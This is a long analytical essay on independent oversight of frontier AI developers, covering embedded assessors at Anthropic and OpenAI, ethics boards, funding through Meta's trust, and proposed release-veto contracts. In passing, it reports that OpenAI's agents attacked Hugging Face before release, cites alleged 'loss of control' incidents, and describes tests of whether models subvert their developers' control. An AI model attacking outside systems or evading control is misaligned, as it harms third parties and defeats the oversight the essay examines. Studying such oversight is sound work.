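Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison is useful for understanding the daily work, but it overstates METR's independence. Banks cannot choose or dismiss their inspectors. Anthropic chose METR, and no law seems to require the company to keep it there. Experts raised the same concern with Reuters about both companies' choice of evaluators.

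#### What the access revealed

METR's report of November 2026 on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research shows what deep access can achieve. METR had apparently begun the investigation before the October announcement. It concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

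The report also let METR correct an impression that Anthropic had given the public. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. The consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version as less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a note from Anthropic that the overall factor might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was not false, but only someone who had seen both versions could point out how close the estimate was to two.

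However, Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, including the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. METR could tell readers that these findings existed, but readers still have to trust its judgement on one of the most important questions in the report. An overseer with a right to the full text could assess the findings directly. The trustees could presumably ask for the full text under their agreement with Anthropic, though it is unclear whether METR reports to them directly.

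### How OpenAI's terms developed

OpenAI has used outside testers since GPT-4, on much tighter terms. It told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that testers of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the final candidates for launch (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). But the contract extracts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required testers to submit publications for written approval, and classed anything they discovered through an unreleased model as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed their work for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Reviewing for accuracy gave it a say over the findings themselves, since companies and their testers can disagree about what is accurate.

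Outsiders got closer access in the summer of 2026, when two METR researchers and one from another safety nonprofit investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They at first had two days on site, and six in total after OpenAI invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Their access was much less useful than it looks because they had too little time. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers.

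METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, also each sent a researcher to study OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents between 21 July and 11 August. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI escorted them on site, lent them devices that never left the building, and let them see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it removed.

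On 12 September, Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment and give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time for the company to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers often give companies this time so that attackers can't exploit a flaw before it is fixed. The delay makes less sense if assessors find that managers ignored a safety rule, because outsiders can't exploit that.

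### The first phase at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers; Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings; and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the resources open to assessors include source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved partway through training. But each assessor gets only what OpenAI has agreed it needs for its particular question.

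#### Scope

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by earning rewards. METR can set its own priorities, choose which records to search and design its own experiments within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, notes that METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents and gave Hugging Face as an example. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI at about the same time, alleged that Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on a second assessment, which would cover the company's monitoring, but they have not agreed on the assessment's scope.

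Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, technical obstacles or intellectual property.

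Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms of access. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will examine how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. They will have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and safety case documents. They can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI a reason to limit its refusals.

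Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training and help to debug them. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. The work may make the models safer, but it is closer to technical consulting than to oversight.

None of the four will have the main job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, and thezvi makes the same complaint. An internal auditor would normally do that job, and is arguably what OpenAI's overseers most need after the summer, when staff saw warning signs before the Hugging Face attack and let the evaluations continue.

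#### Staff interviews

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can ask to speak to more people. If someone OpenAI hasn't chosen approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report.

Apollo also cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from an engineer's careless remark or a misunderstanding. But interviews are most valuable for learning things that nobody has written down, which Apollo would find hardest to confirm without OpenAI's help.

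#### Disputes and conflicts of interest

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the dispute with its contact at the company, and can then take it to executives and the SSC. It can also raise concerns with the SSC directly. This is a useful job for part-time directors, who would settle a specific dispute instead of searching through training records. The terms do not state whether the SSC's decision binds the executives, but if they ignored it, the SSC could presumably use its existing power over safety measures.

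OpenAI reviews and approves the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI's protocols for all assessors also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually restrict the jobs people can take soon afterwards. AI companies have worried that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals, and METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic.

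The more serious conflict for the public is an assessor's interest in pleasing the company. Anthropic has said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Goodfire's independence as an assessor of OpenAI is open to question. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Declining is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire is still an odd choice of assessor because OpenAI might make another offer.

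#### Publication

Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even evidence that supports its conclusions, but may not request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce controls the text of its own report on similar terms, except that it cannot publish results about internal-only models. These are often the newest and most capable models, and the ones the public knows least about.

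OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, so its members will have an account of OpenAI's alignment tests that management neither wrote nor edited. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a follow-up in early 2027, for which OpenAI has said it will also provide information on how test results affect its release decisions. This would help the SSC even more, because it could compare what managers tell it about a release with what an outsider found.

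### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Many safety researchers thought OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She asked people to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. She said staff "help you find your blind spots", which is less likely when conversations are limited to a list of approved names.

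Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had the final say over much of the investigation and could set different terms for each assessor. Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had chosen credible partners and given them worthwhile questions, but he agreed that the access fell far short of the pledge. He noticed that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, but didn't mention what Altman had promised.

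OpenAI replied to NPR that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the list, and that it had a process for confirming things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

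The lack of a standard is a fair reason to begin with a pilot, but a weaker one for restricting staff interviews, because Anthropic had announced much more open terms a month earlier. METR had proposed private staff interviews the day before Anthropic's announcement.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Roughly what the company's risk assessment teams can see, with three exclusions | Selected resources for an agreed question; no Slack |
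| Staff | The company encourages employees to treat METR like colleagues | Apollo needs OpenAI's involvement to speak to unapproved staff |
| Publication | No veto on findings; narrow redactions | Redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Objecting to redactions | METR can dispute them publicly | Apollo and Transluce can explain how they affected the conclusions |

Embedded assessment is "adopted" at Anthropic, though only METR has the full version. At OpenAI it is "adopted in part", and the employee-like access that Altman described is still only "promised". Both companies provide access mostly voluntarily. The assessors' agreements cover particular projects, and either company could let them lapse.

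### Employees who raise concerns

Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could serve as a trusted contact for employees with concerns, such as an engineer who knows that a test was badly designed and could save an outside evaluator weeks of work. The board could take the problem to the directors, and advise the employee on finding a lawyer or even on going to the press or a government agency. Confidentiality would be less of an obstacle than with a complete outsider, since the board is part of the company or under contract to it. Employees would have to know about the board and trust it, and at least one member would need experience with whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues call this role very promising but warn that it could easily make things worse.

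OpenAI has something like this. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) encourages employees to discuss safety concerns with colleagues first. If that fails, they can go to the compliance team or use a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. The compliance team consults experts and may decide that the right people have already considered the question. Otherwise it can pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the SSC "as appropriate". The policy does not list the SSC among the places where employees can take a concern themselves. I grade this "adopted in part" because a concern can reach the overseers, but a team within the company decides whether it does.

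Under the policy, OpenAI handles safety concerns less formally than misconduct. If an employee reports fraud, for example, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, appoints an investigator without a conflict of interest and normally gives an update within 30 days. It states that its review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation. An intentional breach of a safety policy counts as misconduct, but OpenAI lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" among its examples of safety concerns. Someone who reports that a team skipped a required test may therefore get the weaker process unless they can show the team did so on purpose.

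This is partly sensible, since researchers often disagree about risks in good faith and an investigator can't settle every argument. OpenAI also prohibits retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. Employees may go to regulators, law enforcement or legislators without telling the company first, and the policy mentions the California attorney general's hotline.

#### The letter from three dismissed employees

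In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had inappropriately shared information during an outside safety collaboration. About a week after the dismissals, the three wrote to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He says that OpenAI was still writing its policies for such work and that he tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning monitorable. He says he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, and removed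 sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

By contrast, an executive had given Wang access to their email for recruiting, and the company's IT staff failed to revoke the access when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to The Information for an article about new, less monitorable model architectures. They also say nobody had asked them about a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board.

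This is one side's account of a dispute that centres on private messages and unwritten norms, so outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were fair. The letter's main argument doesn't depend on whether they were. If employees don't know which conversations with outside safety researchers could get them fired, many will avoid such conversations, including ones OpenAI would have allowed. The three asked OpenAI to write clear rules for working with outside organisations, to keep its models monitorable, and to honour Altman's promise to evaluators. They worried that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to limit METR's access.

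When OpenAI announced the terms for its assessors a month later, all three saw them as a retreat. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise". Balesni recalled that in his last week at the company, auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why auditors needed to negotiate after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

The January policy does not resolve the problem the letter describes. It protects employees who go to the compliance team or a public authority, but an embedded assessor is neither, and OpenAI lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. Newer agreements may add some protection. Currently, an employee who is not on Apollo's list and doubts a safety test can't discuss it properly with Apollo unless OpenAI knows about the conversation.

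## Money, staff and time

Overseers who are entitled to see all of a company's records still need time to read them, and usually staff or outside experts to help. Schuett and colleagues see only two plausible sources of funding for this work, the company itself and philanthropists. Every board discussed below whose funding is clear has relied on the company.

In the table, a dash marks a gap in the information here. It does not mean that the company has kept the answer secret.

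| Resource | Oversight Board | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI's SSC | Google's 2019 council | DeepMind Health's panel | Axon's first board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $20 million by 2023 | — | — | — | — | Up to $165,000 for members' pay, plus travel |
| Source of money | Meta, through a trust | Anthropic, for resources the trustees request | — | — | DeepMind | Axon |
| Committed in advance | About six years at first; now through 2028 | — | — | — | — | — |
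| Members' pay | Six figures a year, reportedly | — | — | None | None at first | $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 per meeting |
| Expected time | 15 hours a week, reportedly | Part-time | Part-time | Four meetings a year | Four meetings a year | Two meetings a year, plus informal contact |
| Staff | Its own | — | Depends on OpenAI's staff for tests | — | Support staff | Support from the Policing Project, an outside group |
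| Outside experts | Can consult them | Can request resources | Receives one assessor's full findings | — | Could hire them without DeepMind's approval | — |

The figure for Axon assumes that all eleven members accepted the fee and attended both meetings, earning $15,000 each. The Oversight Board has by far the best-documented finances of the six, and the most elaborate protection for its money.

### How Meta's trust protects the money

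Meta pays the Board's members through a trust rather than directly. The trust is meant to make it impossible for the company to stop their pay, or hint that it might, after a ruling that embarrasses it.

Meta transfers several years of funding to a corporate trustee, Brown Brothers Harriman Trust Company of Delaware. Under the trust agreement attached to the Oversight Board Trust's *Deed of Amendment* (2023), Meta cannot revoke the trust and gives up its interest in the money. According to *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (Harris, 2019), the Board submits a budget every year, and the trust approves it and releases the funds. The LLC then pays the Board's members and staff. Because Meta makes no monthly payment, it cannot punish the Board for a single unwelcome ruling by withholding salaries.

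Meta's trust is a Delaware purpose trust, a legal form Anthropic also uses for its trustees. Thomas, Duda and Maurer (2019), writing for business lawyers, called it a "rather creative" way to fund an independent body. Amendments to the trust agreement must come from the individual trustees and need Meta's consent, so Meta can block changes but can't make them alone.

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) says that the Board's co-chairs have joined the trustees as managers of the LLC, which gives the co-chairs a direct part in budget decisions. This probably helps the Board spend its money on what its members think matters, but it doesn't give them any control over how much Meta puts in.

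In 2023, the trustees and Meta widened the trust's purpose beyond the Oversight Board to cover other bodies that might arise under laws on online content. According to the Board, the trust later made a one-time grant to help set up Appeals Centre Europe, which settles users' disputes with Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. Meta's contributions to the trust are therefore not quite the same as the Board's budget.

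### Who decides on the next payment

The trust's protection lasts only until its money runs out. The agreement does not require anyone to add funds, except under two clauses, one on liability and one on financial reporting. Meta decides whether and when to renew the funding, and how much to provide.

| Announced | Contribution | Intended to last |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | $130 million | About six years |
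| July 2022 | $150 million | Three years |
| 2024 | $30 million, or at least $30 million a year | Through 2027 |
| May 2026 | $13 million | Through 2028 |

The Oversight Board described Meta's 2022 contribution as an addition to the first one. Axios called it a three-year commitment in *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022).

The sources conflict over funding in 2024. The Board's annual report describes a single $30 million contribution that topped up the trust. But Rooprai and Singh, citing a Board blog post, reported for Reuters that there was a commitment of at least $30 million a year over three years. Both may be right if the contribution, added to money already in the trust, was enough to guarantee that much spending each year.

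If Meta added only $30 million in 2024, its four contributions total $323 million, or about $36 million a year over the nine years from 2020 to 2028. That is well above the $20 million annual budget that Schuett and colleagues give. Their figure is close to the original plan of $130 million over six years, or about $22 million a year.

The latest extension is much smaller. In May 2026, Carozza announced that Meta had secured the Board's operations through 2028, but gave no amount. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) initially noted the omission, and Rooprai and Singh's version of the story put the amount at $13 million. The Board could have more than that to spend in 2028 if the trust still holds unspent money from earlier contributions. Still, the figure does not seem to be a sign of growing enthusiasm.

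In the summer of 2023, a year after the $150 million commitment, Meta privately threatened to reduce its support unless the Board cut costs or found other income, according to a 2024 Washington Post report in the Sun Journal. The Board later laid off staff. Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a co-chair of the Board, linked the change in its budget to Meta's own cuts. Jennifer Broxmeyer, Meta's director of governance, denied that the company had pressed the Board to eliminate jobs and said it expected to keep funding the Board.

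The Board had tried to become less dependent on Meta. From 2020 its staff approached YouTube, TikTok, Pinterest and other companies, which mostly turned them down. One person familiar with the effort summarised their response as "We don't need to be under the microscope". Schuett and colleagues note that an external board could contract with several companies and spread its costs. Having several clients would also have made it harder for any one of them to threaten the Board's survival, but a company that doesn't want oversight has little reason to pay for it.

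In April 2026, Platformer reported that Meta had significantly reduced the Board's funding for the year and signalled more cuts in 2027 and 2028. Staff were expecting another round of layoffs. It is unclear how Meta can reduce funding it has irrevocably given away. Meta may pay in instalments, and a promised instalment is less secure than money already in the trust. Or the trustees may be spending existing money more slowly because they expect less in future.

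No public evidence shows that the Board has softened a ruling to protect its income. In April 2025, the Board criticised Meta for "hastily" ending fact-checking in the United States, and Meta still renewed the Board's funding 13 months later. The danger is more gradual, because Meta can judge several years of rulings at once when it considers funding. Harris wrote in 2019 that annual reports from the Board and the trust would help assess whether the Board needed more money. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who has studied the Board, told the Post that for the Board to have power, "Meta needs to believe that it is adding value".

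An endowment would avoid this problem. If trustees could safely spend 4% of their capital each year, a $30 million budget would require $750 million, more than twice what Meta seems to have contributed so far.

### What members are paid for

In May 2020, Michael McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, said that members were paid for their time. Facebook expected them to work 15 to 20 hours a month, though he doubted it would take that long, Broadband Breakfast reported. Less than a year later, The New Yorker put the work at about 15 hours a week, for a six-figure salary (quoted in Akhtar, *Facebook is reportedly paying its Oversight Board 6-figure salaries*). That is three to four times the hours Facebook had expected.

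Schuett and colleagues think unpaid service makes sense only for boards with a light workload. Full-time members would understand the company better, but few qualified people could leave their other jobs. Part-time work at a high salary is a reasonable compromise, though it gives members of Meta's Oversight Board a personal reason to want the board to survive. Because a trust funds the board, members don't have to please Meta to receive next month's pay, but the trust can't remove that longer-term interest.

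Independent staff also make it much easier for a board to do without the company's employees. Before the Board took its first cases, Facebook employees sat in on its meetings and practice deliberations, and the company assigned members readings. One member described some of the readings as "just P.R. crap", according to The New Yorker's *Inside the Making of Facebook’s Supreme Court* (2021). Facebook's employees stopped coming after members complained.

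Even with staff and a large budget, the Board can examine only a tiny share of the appeals it receives. In 2024 it received 558,235 appeals, a third more than in 2023, and issued 65 decisions, roughly one for every 8,600 appeals. Thirty-one of those were summary decisions, which a panel makes without a vote of the full Board. Summary decisions helped the Board decide more cases while it was cutting its budget, but the total of 65 counts them the same as full decisions. The Board also blamed some missed deadlines on "staff taking leave during the December holiday period".

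### Four meetings and a year of models

Google's 2019 council would have had little time for reviews in the four meetings a year that Candelon and colleagues criticised. If each meeting included six hours of discussion, a generous estimate, the council would have had only 24 hours a year.

Meta released at least four models between April and July 2026: Muse Spark, Muse Spark 1.1, Muse Video and Muse Image. A council like Google's could have spent six hours on each if Meta had released nothing else that year. If Meta had kept up that pace for twelve months, it would have released twelve models, and the council would have had two hours for each. In that time, its eight members would have had to understand the test results, question the staff and agree on their advice. They would have had no time left for other matters, such as the company's research or its safety rules.

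The gaps between meetings would be just as much of a problem. A model ready a week after one meeting would have to wait almost three months for the next, about as long as Meta took to update Muse Spark. Schuett and colleagues suggest avoiding this by listing events that trigger a special meeting, such as the deployment of a new model.

Counting each person's time separately makes it possible to compare the council with other kinds of oversight. The figures below were calculated by assuming eight-hour days for the Hugging Face investigators, 40-hour weeks for Apollo and 48 working weeks a year for the Oversight Board.

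| Reviewers | Time | Approximate person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Eight members of Google's council | Four six-hour meetings | 192 a year |
| Three investigators of the Hugging Face attack | Six days at OpenAI | 144 for one incident |
| Six Apollo staff at OpenAI | Four months | 4,000 for one assessment |
| Twenty Oversight Board members | Fifteen hours a week | 14,400 a year |

The Hugging Face investigators had too little time to investigate one incident, and Google's council would have had only slightly more for a whole year of Google's AI work. At the reported hours, the Oversight Board's members would have had about 220 person-hours for each of the Board's 65 decisions in 2024, not counting staff time, even though judging a post is usually much easier than judging whether a model is safe.

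These totals exclude any reading Google's council members might have done outside meetings and the hours a board can add by hiring specialists. If just two of the analysts on DeepMind Health's two-week security audit had worked full time, they would have supplied 160 person-hours, nearly as many as a year of Google's council meetings.

Schuett and colleagues are less enthusiastic about outside experts. They point out that a company willing to accept an audit could commission one itself, so a board that pays for another may duplicate the work at considerable cost. That is true if the company would have asked the same questions and published the answers. DeepMind Health's panel chose the questions and published the answers itself, so its audit did more than duplicate what the company could have commissioned.

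More time and money do not necessarily give a board more influence. Axon's board had two official meetings a year and cost very little, yet the company took its advice on facial recognition. The Oversight Board had thousands of hours and millions of dollars, but Meta did not consult it before ending fact-checking in the United States. A small board can be useful if it reviews the general rules for releasing models and leaves reviews of individual models to full-time staff.

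A committee with the formal power to hold back a release can make up for a shortage of time by delaying it. Google's council would have had to finish its advice before the company's launch date or see the model released without it. OpenAI's SSC also has part-time members, but Kolter testified that it had delayed models by asking for more information before its final review.

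## Recommendations no developer has tried

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a model's release, but all its members are directors of OpenAI's nonprofit. No frontier developer seems to have given the same power to outsiders under contract. There is also no public sign of an outside board shared between developers, a central body that oversees such boards, full-time outside members, or published dissents on release decisions.

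Researchers have recommended some of these more firmly than others. Schuett and colleagues list full-time membership only as an option, and they mention central oversight only as a question for further research.

Meta's Oversight Board has a written rule against removing members for their decisions, so that recommendation has been tried, but the rule protects only people who judge posts. No published rule gives the same protection to Anthropic's trustees or the members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

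### A contract with a veto over releases

Under this proposal, a company would sign a contract with a separate organisation and promise not to release certain models without its approval. The organisation could be a nonprofit or a public benefit corporation. Its own directors could make the decisions, or it could hire experts to make them. Schuett and colleagues also describe a version in which the company contracts with the experts itself, but that would give the company direct power over each expert.

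No developer seems to have published such a contract for AI models, so the terms below are invented to show how one might work. Suppose a developer with seven directors gives a veto to an outside board of ten members.

#### What triggers a review

The contract has to list the events that require approval. Deploying a new model is an obvious one, but "deployment" is too vague on its own. A company may not count a trial in one country as deployment, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any release.

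A better clause would cover every model that reaches a danger threshold in the company's safety framework. The company would need approval before giving anyone outside the company access to the model or using it widely internally. The clause should also cover major upgrades, because otherwise the company could get approval for a weak version and strengthen it later. Since a company could avoid review by testing its models badly, an outside evaluator should confirm which models fall below the threshold.

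#### How long the board has

The board could have, for example, 30 days to vote after it receives a complete set of test results. The company needs a deadline because the board could otherwise block a model forever by never voting. If important results are missing, the board needs the right to pause the countdown.

The contract must also specify whether the company can release a model when the board can't agree. Suppose seven of the ten members attend, and five want to stop the release. The company can go ahead if the contract requires six votes to block a model, but has to wait if it requires six votes to approve one.

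#### Who may override it

Schuett and colleagues' paper gives the example of a rule that lets directors override the ethics board with an equal majority. If seven of the ethics board's ten members voted to stop the model, five of the seven directors (70%, rounded up) would have to vote to release it. At Anthropic, whose trustees elect four of the seven directors, at least two of those four would have to join the other three. The same rule would offer much less protection at a company whose chief executive had picked most of the directors.

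#### What a breach costs

Schuett and colleagues note that the contract could include penalties. But a penalty works only if breaking the contract costs the company more than keeping it. Suppose a new model would earn $100 million a week and the board wants eight more weeks of testing. Waiting would cost the company up to $800 million, so ignoring the board and paying a fixed $500 million penalty could be cheaper. A penalty that grew with the model's revenue would work better.

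US law makes this harder because courts generally refuse to enforce a sum that punishes a breach instead of estimating the loss it causes, and the board itself would lose almost nothing if the company ignored it. A court can sometimes order a party to keep its promise, but an order issued after a model's release could not recall copies people had already downloaded. The board would also need money to sue, and asking the company for it at that point would be awkward.

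The closest arrangement is the approval right held by OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which the nonprofit can enforce by removing the company's directors. But people with no other role at OpenAI have no vote, and the public terms include no deadline for the SSC or rule on overrides.

### The panel that was to verify AGI

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI, a decision on which a great deal of money depended. The panel's role does not include judging whether a model is safe, but the agreement is the closest any frontier developer has come to giving outside experts' judgement of its AI contractual force.

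The question was whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under the companies' partnership, Microsoft would lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once it did. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a definition that is hard to apply in a contract. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the companies' attempts to make it more precise. A 2023 agreement reportedly used a financial test, under which OpenAI would have AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

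The 2025 agreement added an independent expert panel, which would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The companies' revenue-sharing deal would last until the panel verified AGI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first.

OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it. Neither could have relied on the other's answer, which is probably why both accepted outside judges. A contract that creates a veto over releases has no such opposing party, because the people a dangerous model would put at risk have not signed it and usually can't enforce it.

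The panel lost most of its importance within six months. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said they had not changed the definition of AGI or the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it. But on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced it would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and no longer be exclusive.

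Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies, and notes that The Verge thought so too. This is an inference, because OpenAI's announcement does not mention the panel. It doesn't mention Microsoft's rights to research methods either, so the panel might still formally exist for that purpose. OpenAI welcomed customers to "the AGI era" when it released GPT-6 Astra in September, but there is no public sign that it asked a panel to verify that it had reached AGI.

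Neither company seems to have named any panel members or explained who would choose them. The agreement is decent evidence that AI companies will accept an outside judgement when a business partner insists on it, but not of how well such a panel would judge, because the panel apparently never had a case.

### One board for several developers

An external board that served several developers could build up more expertise, as Schuett and colleagues point out. It could also compare companies. If one developer claimed that a test was impossible, for example, the board might know that a competitor had already run it.

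A shared board would also weaken the argument that a risky model adds little danger if a competitor's is worse, because the board could hold both companies to the same standard. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board might coordinate the response when tests reveal dangerous abilities, for instance by contacting the government and helping several laboratories pause their research. A board that already worked for those laboratories could do this faster than one that first contacted them during a crisis.

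A shared board also has considerable disadvantages. It would know several companies' secrets, and its members would need legal advice before helping competitors agree on a delay. If it misunderstood a risk, it would make the same mistake at all of those companies.

Microsoft and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board partly tested the idea of a shared board, since both companies used it to review models. But the companies ran it jointly themselves, and the models were all OpenAI's. METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can compare them, but it has no vote on what either company releases. Meta's Oversight Board has offered to help other AI companies, but none has publicly accepted.

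California's legislature considered a more powerful version. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes drafts of the bill that would have let the state's attorney general approve private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. These organizations would have certified AI models as safe and withdrawn certification from any that no longer met their requirements.

The drafts gave developers a reason to seek certification, which was voluntary. An earlier draft made certification a defence to liability if someone sued a developer for an injury or property damage. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the person suing could try to disprove. Losing a certificate would therefore have been expensive.

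Offering certified developers protection from lawsuits avoids having to set a penalty that a company won't simply pay. But certifying organisations that compete for clients may attract them with easier standards, and the public would bear part of the cost if a certified model caused harm. Legislators removed both the certificates and the protection from lawsuits before the bill passed.

### Who would oversee the boards

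A board that can block a valuable product has a lot of power, and its members may be careless, biased or too friendly with the company. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a central "meta oversight board" could oversee the ethics boards of many companies. Tiell and colleagues had already asked for audits of individual committees.

The central body could review a sample of the boards' past decisions without deciding every release again. It could also check members' conflicts of interest, compare how different boards treated similar models, and hear complaints from board members who thought their company was withholding information. But it would need access to confidential files at every company, and somebody would have to choose and pay its members too. A public agency that answers to a legislature would probably be the best final overseer.

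No developer's ethics board answers to an outside body that regularly grades its work. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise OpenAI's nonprofit, but they don't regularly grade the work of its Safety and Security Committee. California is setting up a system closer to this for auditors. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide which auditors qualify as "independent verification organizations" and to write procedures for suspending them.

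The agency must consider six grounds for suspending an auditor, including conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity. Reaching a conclusion that a company dislikes is not one of them. This is close to the protection Schuett and colleagues wanted for board members, with the advantage that the state decides on removal rather than the company. However, one ground is broad, covering any conduct that reasonably calls an auditor's competence into question.

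### Full-time outsiders

Schuett and colleagues compared the existing external boards, and none seemed to require full-time work. A full-time member could follow a model from training to release and learn which test results the engineers distrusted. Such people would be expensive and hard to find.

Only some members would have to work full time. On a board of ten, two full-time members could examine records and interview staff, then brief the other eight. The part-time members would still depend on a briefing, but it would no longer come from management.

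The six METR employees at Anthropic have the kind of access these members would need. They can investigate and publish but can't vote on a release. OpenAI's SSC has a vote, but its members are part-time.

Schuett and colleagues describe two easier ways to bring in knowledge. A board can send members to sit in on meetings of a research team or the company's directors, as the SSC's chair may do at OpenAI. It can also give an outside expert a vote on a single issue. A board of mostly lawyers could add a virologist for a decision about a model that might help people make biological weapons. No developer is publicly known to have given an outside expert a single-issue vote.

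### Reasons and dissents

After each release decision, a board could publish the evidence it saw, the result of the vote, the majority's reasons and any dissent. It could leave out details that would help an attacker, and delay publication until after the launch if necessary. This goes further than the published recommendations that Candelon and colleagues proposed.

Earlier boards published some of their work or planned to. Google's 2019 council was going to publish summaries of its discussions, and Axon's first board issued two annual reports. The Oversight Board publishes its rulings on posts. For AI models, the company usually publishes a report that describes its own tests and defends its own decision. The public learned only from Kolter's court testimony that the SSC had formally requested two delays.

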